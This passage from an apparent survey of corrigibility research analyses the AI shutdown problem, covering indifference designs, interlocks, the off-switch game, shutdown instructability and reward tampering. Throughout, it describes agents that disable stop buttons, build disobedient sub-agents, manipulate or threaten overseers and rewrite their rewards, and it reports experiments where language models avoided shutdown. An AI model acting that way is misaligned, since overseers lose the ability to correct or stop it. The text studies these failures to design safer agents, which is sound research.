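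Holtman's safety-interlock agent needs neither a shutdown utility function nor compensation. Its learning world has an extra node for the agent's mode, m, which is either "go" or "stop". The agent definition is

π(o, s, m) = π*_p(s) if m = go, and the null action if m = stop.

Here π*_p is the best policy in the planning world, and the null action means doing nothing. The mode changes to "stop" when someone presses the button and never changes back.

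The planning world has no node for the mode. People there may still press the button, but the agent carries on as before. Leaving the button alone therefore scores 10, while disabling it or preparing scores 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If someone presses the real button, the agent definition stops the agent. This agent would gain nothing by building an arm to press the button after an unlucky coin toss, because a press in the planning world brings no compensation.

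Holtman adds two automatic limits that also switch the mode to "stop". One applies when the agent has run for longer than a set time, in case nobody can press the button. The other applies when its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a maximum, U_max. This is meant to catch growth in the agent's power, through intelligence or resources, that is too fast for people to react to. If U_max were 15, the agent in the example could work normally, since it expects 10, but it would stop before taking the first step of a plan worth 1,000. The limits are missing from the planning world too, so the agent has no direct incentive to evade them.

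| Design | Leave | Disable | Prepare | Choice | True average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | Disable | 9 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave | 5 |
| Causal indifference | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Prepare | 6.5 |
| Holtman's planner | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave | 5 |

The last column gives the actual average value of each choice when the operators try to press the button half the time. The plain maximiser produces the most value, but nobody can stop it. Among the agents that people can stop, the causally indifferent one does better because it saves its work.

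### Equipment that matters only after a press

The unsaved work is one example of a general failure of utility indifference. If the saved work were worth 1,000 instead of 4, the agent would still not give up one unit of output to save it, because f would subtract that 1,000. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the software halt the machines safely when someone presses the stop button, but it wouldn't if that took even slightly more time or computing power, however severely U_S penalised machines that kept moving.

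Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the coin-and-arm problem, because the method works by cancelling the consequences of shutdown. They also ask how much the agent should give up to preserve its ability to shut down. If it had to preserve that ability however much that took, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking it. Causal indifference handles the problem better. Half of the agent's score comes from the case where the signal arrives, so it will give up one unit of output to save work worth 4. The designers can adjust q if the agent prepares too much or too little.

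Holtman's planner also neglects such equipment, because no shutdown ever happens in its planning world. He suggests that a more advanced agent could follow a prepared shutdown policy, such as parking the machines, instead of doing nothing. But the planner still has no reason to keep the brakes working for a shutdown, unless working brakes also increase its reward during normal operation.

### Sub-agents without a stop button

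A sub-agent is an agent that another agent builds to help it. Suppose the stop-button agent can build one of two sub-agents. An obedient sub-agent, which stops when people press the button, raises the output from 10 to 11. A disobedient one raises it to 12 but keeps running after a press, which scores −20 under U_S. If the operators stop the agent and an obedient sub-agent, the outcome is worth 0.

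A utility-indifferent agent compares 12 with 11 and builds the disobedient helper, because the compensation cancels the −20. Holtman's planner makes the same choice, because the helper's disobedience has no consequences in the planning world. A causally indifferent agent scores the disobedient helper at 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × (−20) = −4 and the obedient one at 1/2 × 11 + 1/2 × 0 = 5.5, so it builds the obedient one. This result depends on U_S counting everything the agent has set in motion. If U_S measured only whether the original machine had stopped, the disobedient helper would score 6 and the agent would build it instead.

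The same difference appears in the assumptions behind Carey and Everitt's results. Utility indifference guarantees that an agent obeys the button only if the agent can still shut everything down, whatever it did beforehand to maximise U_N. Causal indifference needs only one policy that preserves this ability, because the agent then has reason to choose it. Both guarantees also assume that people can still tell when they should press the button, and neither kind of indifference ensures that they can.

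Holtman addresses the sub-agent problem with the limit on expected utility, U_max. The planning world includes any sub-agents the planner intends to build, so their combined power counts towards the limit. If the planner predicts that a new sub-agent will make it very powerful, it stops before finishing the sub-agent. But if the combination crosses the limit only after the sub-agent is running, the interlock stops the original agent and leaves the sub-agent running. He considers the general problem of stopping every sub-agent in an emergency unsolved.

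### Threats and resistance

An agent that is indifferent to the stop signal can still have a reason to influence the people who send it. Holtman gives the example of a planner rewarded for making paperclips, which might threaten to kill people unless they help. In the planning world, people may be more likely to give in to threats if the agent first blocks their access to the button, so blocking it would increase the agent's utility. That causal path doesn't pass through the stop signal, so none of the three designs removes it.

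Holtman says that overseers should watch for attempts to block the stop button. If the planner predicts that people will always reach the button first, it gains nothing by trying to block it. If it predicts that the agent will get there first, the plan's expected utility may exceed U_max, and the agent stops before it begins. But the agent would be unsafe if the plan's expected utility were high enough for the planner to choose it without exceeding U_max.

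Taylor describes a related problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a stop button fails, people try other means of stopping the agent, such as bombs. An agent that plans for the button failing therefore has an incentive to keep people from resisting, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically.

Suppose, in the stop-button example, that people cut the power if pressing the button has no effect, reducing the output to 0. The agent can persuade them beforehand not to do this, but that lowers its score by 1. In Holtman's planning world, people try the button half the time and it never works, so leaving everything alone scores 5 and persuading them scores 9. The planner therefore has reason to manipulate the people who might use the button, even though it has no reason to disable the button itself.

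Causal indifference and counterfactual compensation have the same weakness, since both involve cases where people try to press the button and an intervention keeps it unpressed. Conditional compensation largely avoids this, because when a working button stays unpressed, usually nobody has tried to press it, so the agent expects little resistance. However, conditional compensation is the method that led the agent to build the arm. One could tell people never to use force if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

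### Bad bets and ignored warnings

These agents choose their actions using odds that the designers know to be wrong, and other people can exploit that. A causally indifferent agent treats the button's position as unrelated to whether anyone reaches for it. If people reach for the button half the time, the agent assigns a one-in-four chance to someone reaching for it and the button staying up. With a working button, this almost never happens. The agent would still pay 2 for a ticket worth 10 if someone reaches for the button and it stays up, and would nearly always lose its money.

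A utility-indifferent agent makes the simpler mistake of accepting a bet that gains 1 if nobody presses the button and loses 100 if somebody does, because the compensation makes up for the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke say designers may want this kind of "effective disbelief". For an event that the agent cannot influence, they produce it simply by fixing the agent's reward at a constant whenever the event happens. The agent then behaves exactly as if the event were impossible, which also leads it to accept bad bets.

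The agents also fail to use reliable warnings. Suppose the agent learns from a signal, before it acts, whether the operators are about to press the button. People would want it to prepare after a warning and carry on otherwise, which averages 7. The causally indifferent agent prepares every time, because the warning carries no information about its imaginary coin, and averages 6.5. Holtman's planner never prepares and averages 5.

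Commenters on the post about ignoring a channel disagreed about whether this is a fault. One said the design works as intended, since a warning matters only through its connection to the button. Another wanted an agent that would notice signs of a coming shutdown, conclude that its goal was probably wrong, and immediately limit the damage, without trying to influence the button. Nobody in the discussion had a stable rule for achieving both.

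Even an agent without these design faults could damage its stop button by accident, for instance through a random exploratory action. Holtman argues that designers cannot prove such risks are zero, and should give a powerful agent several independent safety mechanisms. For regulation, *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly recommends permissions and outside controls that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it.

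### Agents with no preference about how long they run

All three designs give the agent a single scale on which it can compare any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to give up that scale. His paper *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems about agents whose choices meet seemingly modest conditions. As *The Law of Stop* summarises them, such agents will often try to prevent or cause a press of the stop button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it can also strengthen the agent's incentive to interfere with the button.

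Thornley's alternative is an agent with "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the agent. Under the definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent may prefer making ten paperclips in a week to making nine in a week, but it has no preference between a week-long run and a day-long run, whatever it achieves in either.

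Having no preference between the two runs is different from valuing them equally. An agent that valued them equally would prefer the shorter run if it contained one extra paperclip, while a POST agent would still have no preference. Designers therefore don't have to calculate a compensating reward that keeps the two outcomes equal in value, and good or bad luck during a run cannot make the agent prefer one of them.

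*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind with reinforcement learning. The agents collect coins in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid, and can make the game last longer by moving onto a button. The researchers measure whether an agent is neutral, meaning that it brings about each possible game length equally often, and whether it is useful, meaning that it collects many coins for the length of game it is in. The training reward, called DReST, is meant to make the agents neutral.

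In the stop-button example, disabling the button fails the neutrality test because it leads only to long runs. Leaving the button alone passes, as does preparing, because in each case half the runs are long and half are short. One can score each run as a share of the best result possible at its length. Leaving the button alone achieves 100% in long runs and 0% in short ones, an average of 50%. Preparing achieves 90% in long runs and 100% in short ones, an average of 95%. An agent that was both neutral and useful in this sense would prepare, as the causally indifferent agent does.

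However, a neutral agent won't necessarily leave the button to people. In a game with two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent moves onto the button in half of its runs, which extends the game. This does little harm in a gridworld where the agent's moves alone decide how long the game lasts. But if human operators normally stopped an agent in one run out of ten, an agent that aimed for equal odds of stopping and continuing would have to cause extra shutdowns. A deployed agent would need to accept whatever odds the operators' decisions produced.

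*The Law of Stop* also describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer (2026) that takes the opposite approach, building an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Such an agent would not resist its stop button, but if people wanted it to keep working, it might do harm to make them switch it off. Soares and colleagues warned about this incentive when they considered rewarding shutdown too highly.

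## Checking whether the human is in control

A working stop button protects people only if they know when to press it. An agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason either to mislead its overseer about whether to press it or to keep her informed. If the agent can get slightly more utility by doing something that happens to confuse her, it will. Carey and Everitt therefore define human control in terms of the joint behaviour of the agent and the overseer, and test the known designs against that definition.

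### The shutdown problem

Their diagram contains the chain

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

D₁ is what the agent does before the overseer makes her request, H, where H = 0 means "shut down". D₂ is the agent's response. S = 0 if the agent and all its sub-agents have shut down. U is the human's utility, which may differ from the agent's reward. H is a chance node, so the model allows for an overseer who behaves irrationally. Because D₂ and S are separate, the diagram can represent an agent that tries to obey but can't because it built disobedient sub-agents at D₁. It can also represent a person who shuts the agent down whatever it decides.

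A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. Zero stands for a neutral level, which the modeller can set wherever people require.

The running example is a chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time users spend talking to it. Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half the users and −1 to the other half, and a shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. Left alone, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they would be better off without it. If it manipulates them, they ask for the opposite. Three of its possible policies are:

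- **Respect and obey.** The chatbot talks only to the users who benefit, which is worth 1/2 on average.
- **Manipulate and obey.** It talks only to the users it harms, which is worth −1/2.
- **Manipulate and invert.** It manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so this is worth 1/2 again.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

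- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down if the overseer asks it to, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** the overseer asks for shutdown whenever E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H]. Here pa_H is the information she has, and U_{S=0} is the utility she would get if the agent shut down.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The definition of obedience uses an intervention, so it covers even requests that the overseer would never make, whereas weak shutdown instructability covers only requests that can occur.

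The agent is partly responsible for the overseer's vigilance, because its decision at D₁ affects what she knows and how she reacts. She can be vigilant even if she asks for shutdown more often than necessary. An overseer who knew nothing could be vigilant by always asking. Better information about the agent's plans lets her ask less often.

Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For instance, it could take over an electricity network so that switching it off would cause a blackout. A vigilant overseer would then have good reason to leave it running.

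The three conditions together guarantee that a policy is beneficial. Suppose that, given some information pa_H the overseer might have, the agent's policy were worse for her than a shutdown. Vigilance means that she would ask for a shutdown, and obedience means that she would get one. Her utility would then equal that of a shutdown, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore E[U | pa_H] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa_H] for every pa_H. Averaging over pa_H gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution means that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

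The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular run can still go badly. An agent can also satisfy it by always shutting down immediately.

### Serving people without obeying them

The manipulate-and-invert chatbot fails the obedience condition but serves its users as well as the respectful one does. Carey and Everitt call such a policy shutdown aligned, meaning that the agent shuts down whenever the overseer would need it to, whether or not she asks. A policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial, by almost the same proof, and needs less supervision. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the chatbot's policy is shutdown aligned without being shutdown instructable.

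A chatbot can have one of the two properties without the other when people change their minds. Suppose users now care only about being obeyed, and gain 1 if the chatbot does as they ask and lose 1 if it doesn't. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask, so they lose 1. A chatbot that always shut down would obey half the time, so they would get 0 on average.

Alex Turner proposed the term "non-obstruction" in 2020 for the property this chatbot lacks. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of possible changes in people's values and behaviour if, after each change, the policy is at least as good for them as a shutdown.

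| Chatbot policy | Expected utility | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate and obey | −1/2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Manipulate and invert | 1/2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The users in the last row count as vigilant only because the chatbot never keeps talking to someone it harms, so they never need to stop it.

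Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. Their definition requires certainty because, if a policy has any chance of disobeying or of leaving the overseer unaware that she should intervene, some utility function makes that lapse so bad that a shutdown would have been better. The theorem leaves out caution, since an agent that has made itself indispensable can easily be better than a shutdown.

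They also found that a shutdown-aligned agent must keep the human vigilant and follow her requests if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down and remains unsure what she wants. This result doesn't apply to the manipulative chatbot because the chatbot can work out exactly what each user wants.

### Why indifference is not enough

Utility indifference and causal indifference both fail in an example from the paper's appendix. An agent can raise its reward by manipulating its operator, who wants a shutdown half the time. Without manipulation, he asks for a shutdown exactly when he wants one, but after manipulation he sometimes fails to ask, and in those cases his utility is −4.

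The utility-indifferent agent plans as if the operator were certain to let it continue, so it manipulates him and collects the extra reward. It then obeys whatever he says. The causally indifferent agent does the same, because manipulation earns it more if the request is to continue and no less if the request is to stop. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, below the neutral level. Holtman's planner would also manipulate him, since its planning world contains no shutdown.

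None of these agents manipulates the operator in order to change his request. His confusion is a side effect, so a test for instrumental control incentives doesn't detect the problem.

### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to want the human's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. This is a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a form of value learning.

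The robot is considering an action worth U_a to the human. It can act immediately, bypassing her, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. If the human knows which case it is and chooses rationally, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits. Its incentive to wait is

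Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

where π(U_a) is the probability that she allows an action worth U_a. Here Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. Her decision has value of information, because it shows whether U_a is positive or negative.

The argument depends on this connection between her decision and her utility. If lightning operated the switch and let the action through half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

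If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so it would wait only if e were below 0.05. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be for waiting to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child access to an off switch.

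For a robot whose belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its utility rises. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices are informative, and this gain disappears as σ² approaches zero. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

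Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### How the reason to defer breaks down

The off-switch game assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

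A robot can also become less deferential as it learns from the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and infers the human's preferences from her orders. The paper proves that the best such robot follows every order if and only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. This is an advantage if the robot understands her preferences correctly, because it can then do better for her than by following every order.

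If the robot's model of the human is wrong, the advantage can become a loss. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, ten features of each action mattered to the human. Robots whose model omitted some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model included irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better than a robot that followed every order. As a safeguard, a robot can follow its first ten orders whatever they are, and check whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying.

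Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such checks catch only the errors their designers expect, whereas a shutdown button has to work when everything else has failed. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The system has the correct odds, but one time in ten a programmer's sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty system always takes the risky action, even when asked to shut down, because it expects to gain at least 2 either way. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of runs and lowers the average by 2.5. No other run can gain more than 2, so the average is below zero whatever the human does, and the system is not worth running.

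If programmers hard-code the system to shut down on request, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the system can avoid the situation in which the button works, a faulty system will avoid it and the heavy loss returns. Carey would still rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on the agent's entire prior and reward function being correct.

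An agent's wrong belief about people can do similar damage even when the reward function is correct. In another example from Carey and Everitt's appendix, users are equally likely to want one of three responses. To reproduce their figures, suppose that one response is a shutdown, worth 0, and that the other two are services, worth 1 to users who want them and −1 to everyone else. The agent can manipulate users for a small gain, and believes that doing so scrambles their requests predictably. A CIRL agent manipulates them and unscrambles their requests, expecting to get slightly more than 2/3. If users answer accurately despite the manipulation, the unscrambling turns correct requests into wrong ones, and the agent gets about −2/3. An agent that left users alone and did what they asked would get 2/3 in either case.

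Even an agent with accurate beliefs and the right goal may have reason to bypass its overseer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to a human and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the earlier paper's main finding is that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For example, an assistant may see that an action is good but expect the human, who can't see this, to block it. The assistant can then serve her better by acting without asking.

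*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more optimistic. It argues that an emphatic request to stop is strong evidence of danger, so an agent that cares about people's preferences will often comply even if it would otherwise prefer to continue. It compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it found on a walk but drops it when told to. The paper also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three leading models, a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply.

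These results suggest that some resistance comes from unclear instructions. They provide little evidence about an agent with a faulty model, which may misread even a clear request. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers agents that treat their goal as settled, so that a human override can only hinder that goal. It accepts that rewarding deference in training might prevent this, as long as the deference carries over to situations unlike those in training.

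### Making control a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm builds their definition of shutdown instructability into the agent's decision problem. The agent maximises its reward R, but may choose only among policies that are obedient and cautious and that ensure vigilance. If any such policy exists, the algorithm's output is shutdown instructable by definition.

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, but designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. Corrigibility is supposed to protect people when the designers have got that function wrong, so Carey and Everitt don't consider the algorithm a complete solution.

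One proposal is to approximate the constraints. Other AI systems could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or the agent could learn to explain its plans' consequences to her. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could approximate caution. It is an open question whether these methods come close enough to guaranteeing that the overseer is vigilant. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but someone still has to define what shutdown means for an agent that runs a power grid or has delegated its work to other agents.

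### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate scores, which avoids the need for the human's full utility function. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority score can never outweigh a higher-priority one.

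For example, suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, any side effect scores −1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 14 points. By waiting, the agent could lose at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for side effects and 2 for the task, a total of 13. It therefore always waits, however useful the action would be. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences to do this.

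Nayebi proved that in a single round such an agent waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, even if the human is irrational or sees only part of the situation. But he also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a careless overseer who approves everything can get a bad outcome from a perfectly corrigible agent. To guarantee a benefit, he also assumes Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution. Truthfulness helps with vigilance but doesn't ensure it, since true statements can leave out what matters. Among equally harmless truths, the agent picks whichever leads to the highest task score, so if that score is wrong, the agent may pick the truths most likely to win approval.

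The guarantees weaken over many rounds. A violation now might bring rewards later, so the safety weights have to outweigh all the discounted future rewards. Raising the weights achieves this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2, meaning that a reward counts for less than half as much with each step of delay. If γ is 1/2 or higher, designers would also have to cap the rewards. Nayebi's bound on the probability of a violation also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.4 and ten rounds, it multiplies the combined error in learning and planning by more than 6,000.

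His bound on human benefit over many rounds is even weaker. It applies only if the expected task score in every safe round is at least the maximum possible score, which no round can exceed. The bound therefore guarantees a benefit only when every safe round earns the maximum and the agent makes no errors.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, because that algorithm could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem). But it is feasible to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

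*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method closer to the indifference designs. The method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected every update. In navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems trained this way accepted shutdowns and new goals while still performing well. Even if an agent accepts corrections, the overseer still has to know when to give them.

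### Behaviour or intention

Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers, which is a condition on its intentions. Shutdown instructability concerns only the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt chose this definition because people can test behaviour without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that it maximises utility. The definition also makes control depend on both the agent and its overseer, so an agent that is safe with an expert may not be safe with a novice.

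The behavioural definition permits some manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent may influence people's moods, preferences or instructions on matters other than shutdown, if it does enough good to make up for it. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and most people would not call that agent corrigible.

Potham (2025) starts from motivation, proposing AI models whose only goal is to empower a designated person to guide and correct them. *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes reducing the concept to a bare minimum and solving that first. Good intentions towards the button are not enough, since the indifferent agents did not intend to change the operator's request and still left him worse off. But a definition based on behaviour is only as useful as the tests people can run, and an agent may behave differently once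 its situation changes.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines how small changes to an agent's setting affect whether it shuts down. It proves that if every nearly optimal policy shuts down within N steps on average in one setting, then policies close enough to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar setting. The exception is an agent that can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which it can escape. An arbitrarily small change to the setting can add such a state and turn an agent that reliably shuts down into one that never does.

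## Letting people change the reward function while the agent runs

A stop button lets people halt an agent that is making a mistake, but they often want to correct its goal and let it keep working. Holtman imagines owners who want an agent to maximise human happiness but can't express happiness as a program. They start with a reward function that counts smiling people. When the agent begins to make people smile with drugs, the owners replace the function with one that counts only smiling people who haven't taken any. This works only if the agent has no reason to block the replacement or to supply one of its own.

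### Two agents with an input terminal

Holtman gives the owners an input terminal, through which they can upload a new reward function while the agent runs. A stop button on the terminal can send a function they prepared earlier for emergencies. In the learning world, he splits the state at each step t into I_t, the signal from the terminal, and X_t, everything else. The signal is itself a reward function, so the reward is

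R_t = I_t(X_t, X_{t+1}).

In other words, whichever function the terminal is sending at step t scores what happens in the rest of the world during that step.

The first of his two agents is a factual planner, whose planning world copies this structure. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or make none and enter a new function that gives 10^10000 at every step, whatever happens. Over two steps, making paperclips is worth at most 10 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. Entering the new function is worth 10^10000 × γ, so the factual planner enters it. It would also fight people for control of the terminal, since even a 1% chance of winning is worth 10^9998 × γ.

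The other agent has the same learning world but a different planning world. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that every reward depends on I_0, the signal at the moment of planning, instead of the signal at that reward's time step. He also deletes the arrows from later signals to later actions. Entering the huge function now changes no reward in the planning world. Both actions have the same effect on the next step's reward, but making paperclips earns 10 more at the current step, so the agent makes paperclips.

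The agent still accepts updates, because it builds a new planning world at every step. If the owners upload a different function tomorrow, that function becomes I_0 in tomorrow's planning world, and the agent pursues it from then on.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already built an agent that behaves the same way. The agent receives a corrective reward whenever its reward function changes, like the one in Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for planned switches. Holtman proved that this agent always acts as if its current reward function would never change. But in a causal influence diagram, it looks the same as an agent without the correction, because the correction is part of the reward formula and adds no arrows. With separate learning and planning worlds, a reader can see which arrows are missing.

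In his simulations, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Its original reward function gives 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After the agent's sixth action, people who have become more worried about global warming upload a new function that gives −2 for a petrol car and still 1 for an electric one. At each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the update by L steps.

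Under the original function, the agent loses 2 points for each step of lobbying and gains 10 for each full step of delay, because it gets 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Without the corrective reward, the agent lobbies, and if L is high enough, the people never make the update. With the correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the levels Holtman tried, from 0 to 5. It also wouldn't interfere if people later restored the petrol function, even if that was a mistake.

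### Judging the future by the current reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems*, Everitt and colleagues treat the problem more generally. They add two kinds of node to a Markov decision process: Θ_*, the intended reward function, and Θ_t, the implemented reward function at step t. The agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), while its designers would like it to maximise R(S_t; Θ_*). The next implemented function, Θ_{t+1}, depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action, so both people and the agent can change it. The path

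A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

means that the implemented function can have an instrumental control incentive.

Users hope the implemented reward function will match the intended one if certain conditions hold, such as the agent not modifying its code. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking these conditions. For example, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might design an update that always gives it the maximum reward. They compare this with experiments in which rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode forgot to eat and sleep.

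The main example extends the grid of rocks and diamonds. Two squares hold the rewards for objects in the goal area, one for rocks and one for diamonds. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on the square. The user occupies another square. When the agent steps there, the rewards change to what the user wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values. The user assumes the agent won't walk around the user's square or step on the reward squares.

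An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. Nayebi proved more generally that a plain reward maximiser will rewire its reward whenever it can, if the tampered reward is higher than every genuine one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would also have to stop people from ending the tampering, which gives it reason to protect itself and to hide its plans until it can carry them out.

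Evidence from real systems is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but retraining the models not to cheat didn't eliminate it. According to the review, it is unclear how often this would happen without such a series of tasks.

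One remedy is to change which function judges the future. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over later steps t, so each state counts according to the function in force at the time. Everitt and colleagues instead have the agent maximise

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k),

where m is the last step. They call this current-RF optimisation, with RF short for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on machines that can rewrite all of their own code. An agent that currently gets +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds gains nothing by flipping the diamond reward, because it still counts a diamond in the goal area as a loss.

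### Foreseeing a change of goal or ignoring it

An agent of this kind may act inconsistently over time. Suppose its reward function switches from favouring rocks to favouring diamonds halfway through an episode. The agent pushes rocks into the goal area, then pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. Designers have to decide whether its plans should account for such reversals.

If they should, the agent has reason to prevent the change. Everitt and colleagues draw the decision at each step as a separate agent with its own reward function. The diagram then contains the path

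A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3,

where R_3 is the reward at step 3 according to the function in force at step 1. The agent at step 1 can influence the next reward function, which influences the next action, which affects an outcome it cares about. It does best by keeping the function as it is, so that its later actions serve its present goal. In the grid, it avoids both the user and the reward squares and gathers rocks.

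Alternatively, the agent can plan as if it would pursue its current reward function for the rest of the episode. Its planning diagram has no path from an action through a later reward function to a reward, so it has no reason to influence later functions. In the grid, it goes straight across the user's square, which corrects its rewards, and then gathers diamonds. Holtman's safer agent works this way. Its rewards depend only on the current signal, and its diagram omits the arrows from later signals to later actions, so it doesn't expect an update to change what it does.

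| Agent | Function that judges future states | Expected later behaviour | Result in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The one in force at the time | Maximises observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers everything |
| Foresees changes | The current one | Follows whichever function is then in force | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Ignores changes | The current one | Follows the current function | Crosses the user's square and gathers diamonds |

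The agent that ignores changes succeeds here partly because of the layout. It has no reason to avoid the user or look for them. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would never get the correction and would gather rocks. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and might step on a reward square on its way. *The Veto Variable* attributes a similar warning to a 2016 paper by Everitt and others, which found that an agent unaware of the effects of changing itself may change itself out of indifference.

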